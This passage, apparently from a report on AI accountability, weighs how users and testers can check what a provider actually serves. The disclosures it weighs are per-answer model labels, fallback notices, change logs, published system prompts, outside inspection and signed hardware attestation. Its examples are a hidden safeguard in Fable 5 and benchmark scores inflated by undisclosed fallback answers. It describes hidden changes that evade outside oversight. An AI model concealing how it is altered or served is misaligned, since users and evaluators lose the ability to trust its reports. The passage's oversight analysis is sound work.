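The tester still has to guess which behaviour to look for, and Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic investigation. Some companies already let paying customers retrain their models, but would have to modify the service to let customers restrict which weights change.

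### What the provider can supply

The provider can look up the answers to many questions that outsiders struggle with. The table lists what the provider could disclose and how much a user who doesn't trust everything the company says could learn from each disclosure.

| Disclosure | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model name on each answer | Which model the provider claims wrote it | Hidden prompts, adjustments, new weights under the old name |
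| Fallback notice | That the provider reported a switch | Whether other switches went unreported |
| Change log | What the provider announced, and when | Unlisted changes, and the effect on answers |
| Published system prompt | The text the provider says it uses | Whether this conversation used it, and every other layer |
| Outside inspection | What the inspectors found at the time | Later changes and anything they had no access to |

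Labelling each answer with the model's name would not have revealed the hidden safeguard in Fable 5, because every weakened answer did come from Fable 5. A useful label would also have to identify the version of the prompt and of any adjustments. If two neighbours got different version codes with their answers, they would know that the provider had treated them differently. They could not establish this by questioning the model from one account each, however many questions they asked.

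Fallback notices have already helped professional testers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how several organisations tested Fable 5 after its release. Because refusals and switches to Opus 4.8 were recorded, the testing company Vals AI could publish two scores. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Vals AI included Opus 4.8's answers, and 55.56% when it counted refusals as failures. Testers who saw only the first score would have badly overestimated how much of the work Fable 5 was doing. The record also has to be easy to find. Claude Code noted each switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs.

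The revised system card has a fairly good change log. The entry for 11 June lists every section that Anthropic changed when it made the safeguard visible. The revised card also describes the first version, including early prototypes that caused repeated failures of reasoning. But its main description of the safeguard now covers only the visible version, and readers who want the original wording have to rely on copies such as Willison's. A change log is much more useful if the old text stays available beside the new.

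A published prompt would be stronger evidence if the provider's software published every version automatically, because a missing line would then be harder to explain as an oversight. xAI's software didn't do this in July 2025.

Outside inspection is the only item in the table that can normally identify a cause. An inspector who can read the serving software and its settings can find a bias in the sampling directly, which is much quicker than inferring it from thousands of answers. Inspectors who can only run statistical tests on the model's internals have a harder task. Srivastava calculates that, with a detector for the hidden state that is right 90% of the time, about 61,700 samples of real use would be enough to estimate the overall rate of harm to within five percentage points. Estimating it to within 0.01 points, roughly the precision needed for a 0.03% safeguard, would take about 15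 billion samples by the same cautious formula.

Anthropic did most of the testing in the Fable 5 system card itself, although it also gave outside evaluators different versions of the model. Evaluators who test a version other than the one on sale can miss whatever the provider adds later. Camargo proposes attestation as a remedy, in which secure hardware signs a statement of what is running. The statement contains the time and a hash (a short code calculated from a file) for the weights, sampling settings, adjustments and serving software. Changing a file almost always changes its hash, so users could see that something had changed without the provider having to reveal trade secrets.

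Attestation would establish whether the declared system is the one that answered, but not whether that system is fair. The signature is just as valid if the signed settings favour one laptop maker, and a hash alone doesn't show what the settings contain. Someone users trust still has to read the files behind the hashes and publish a description of what those files do.
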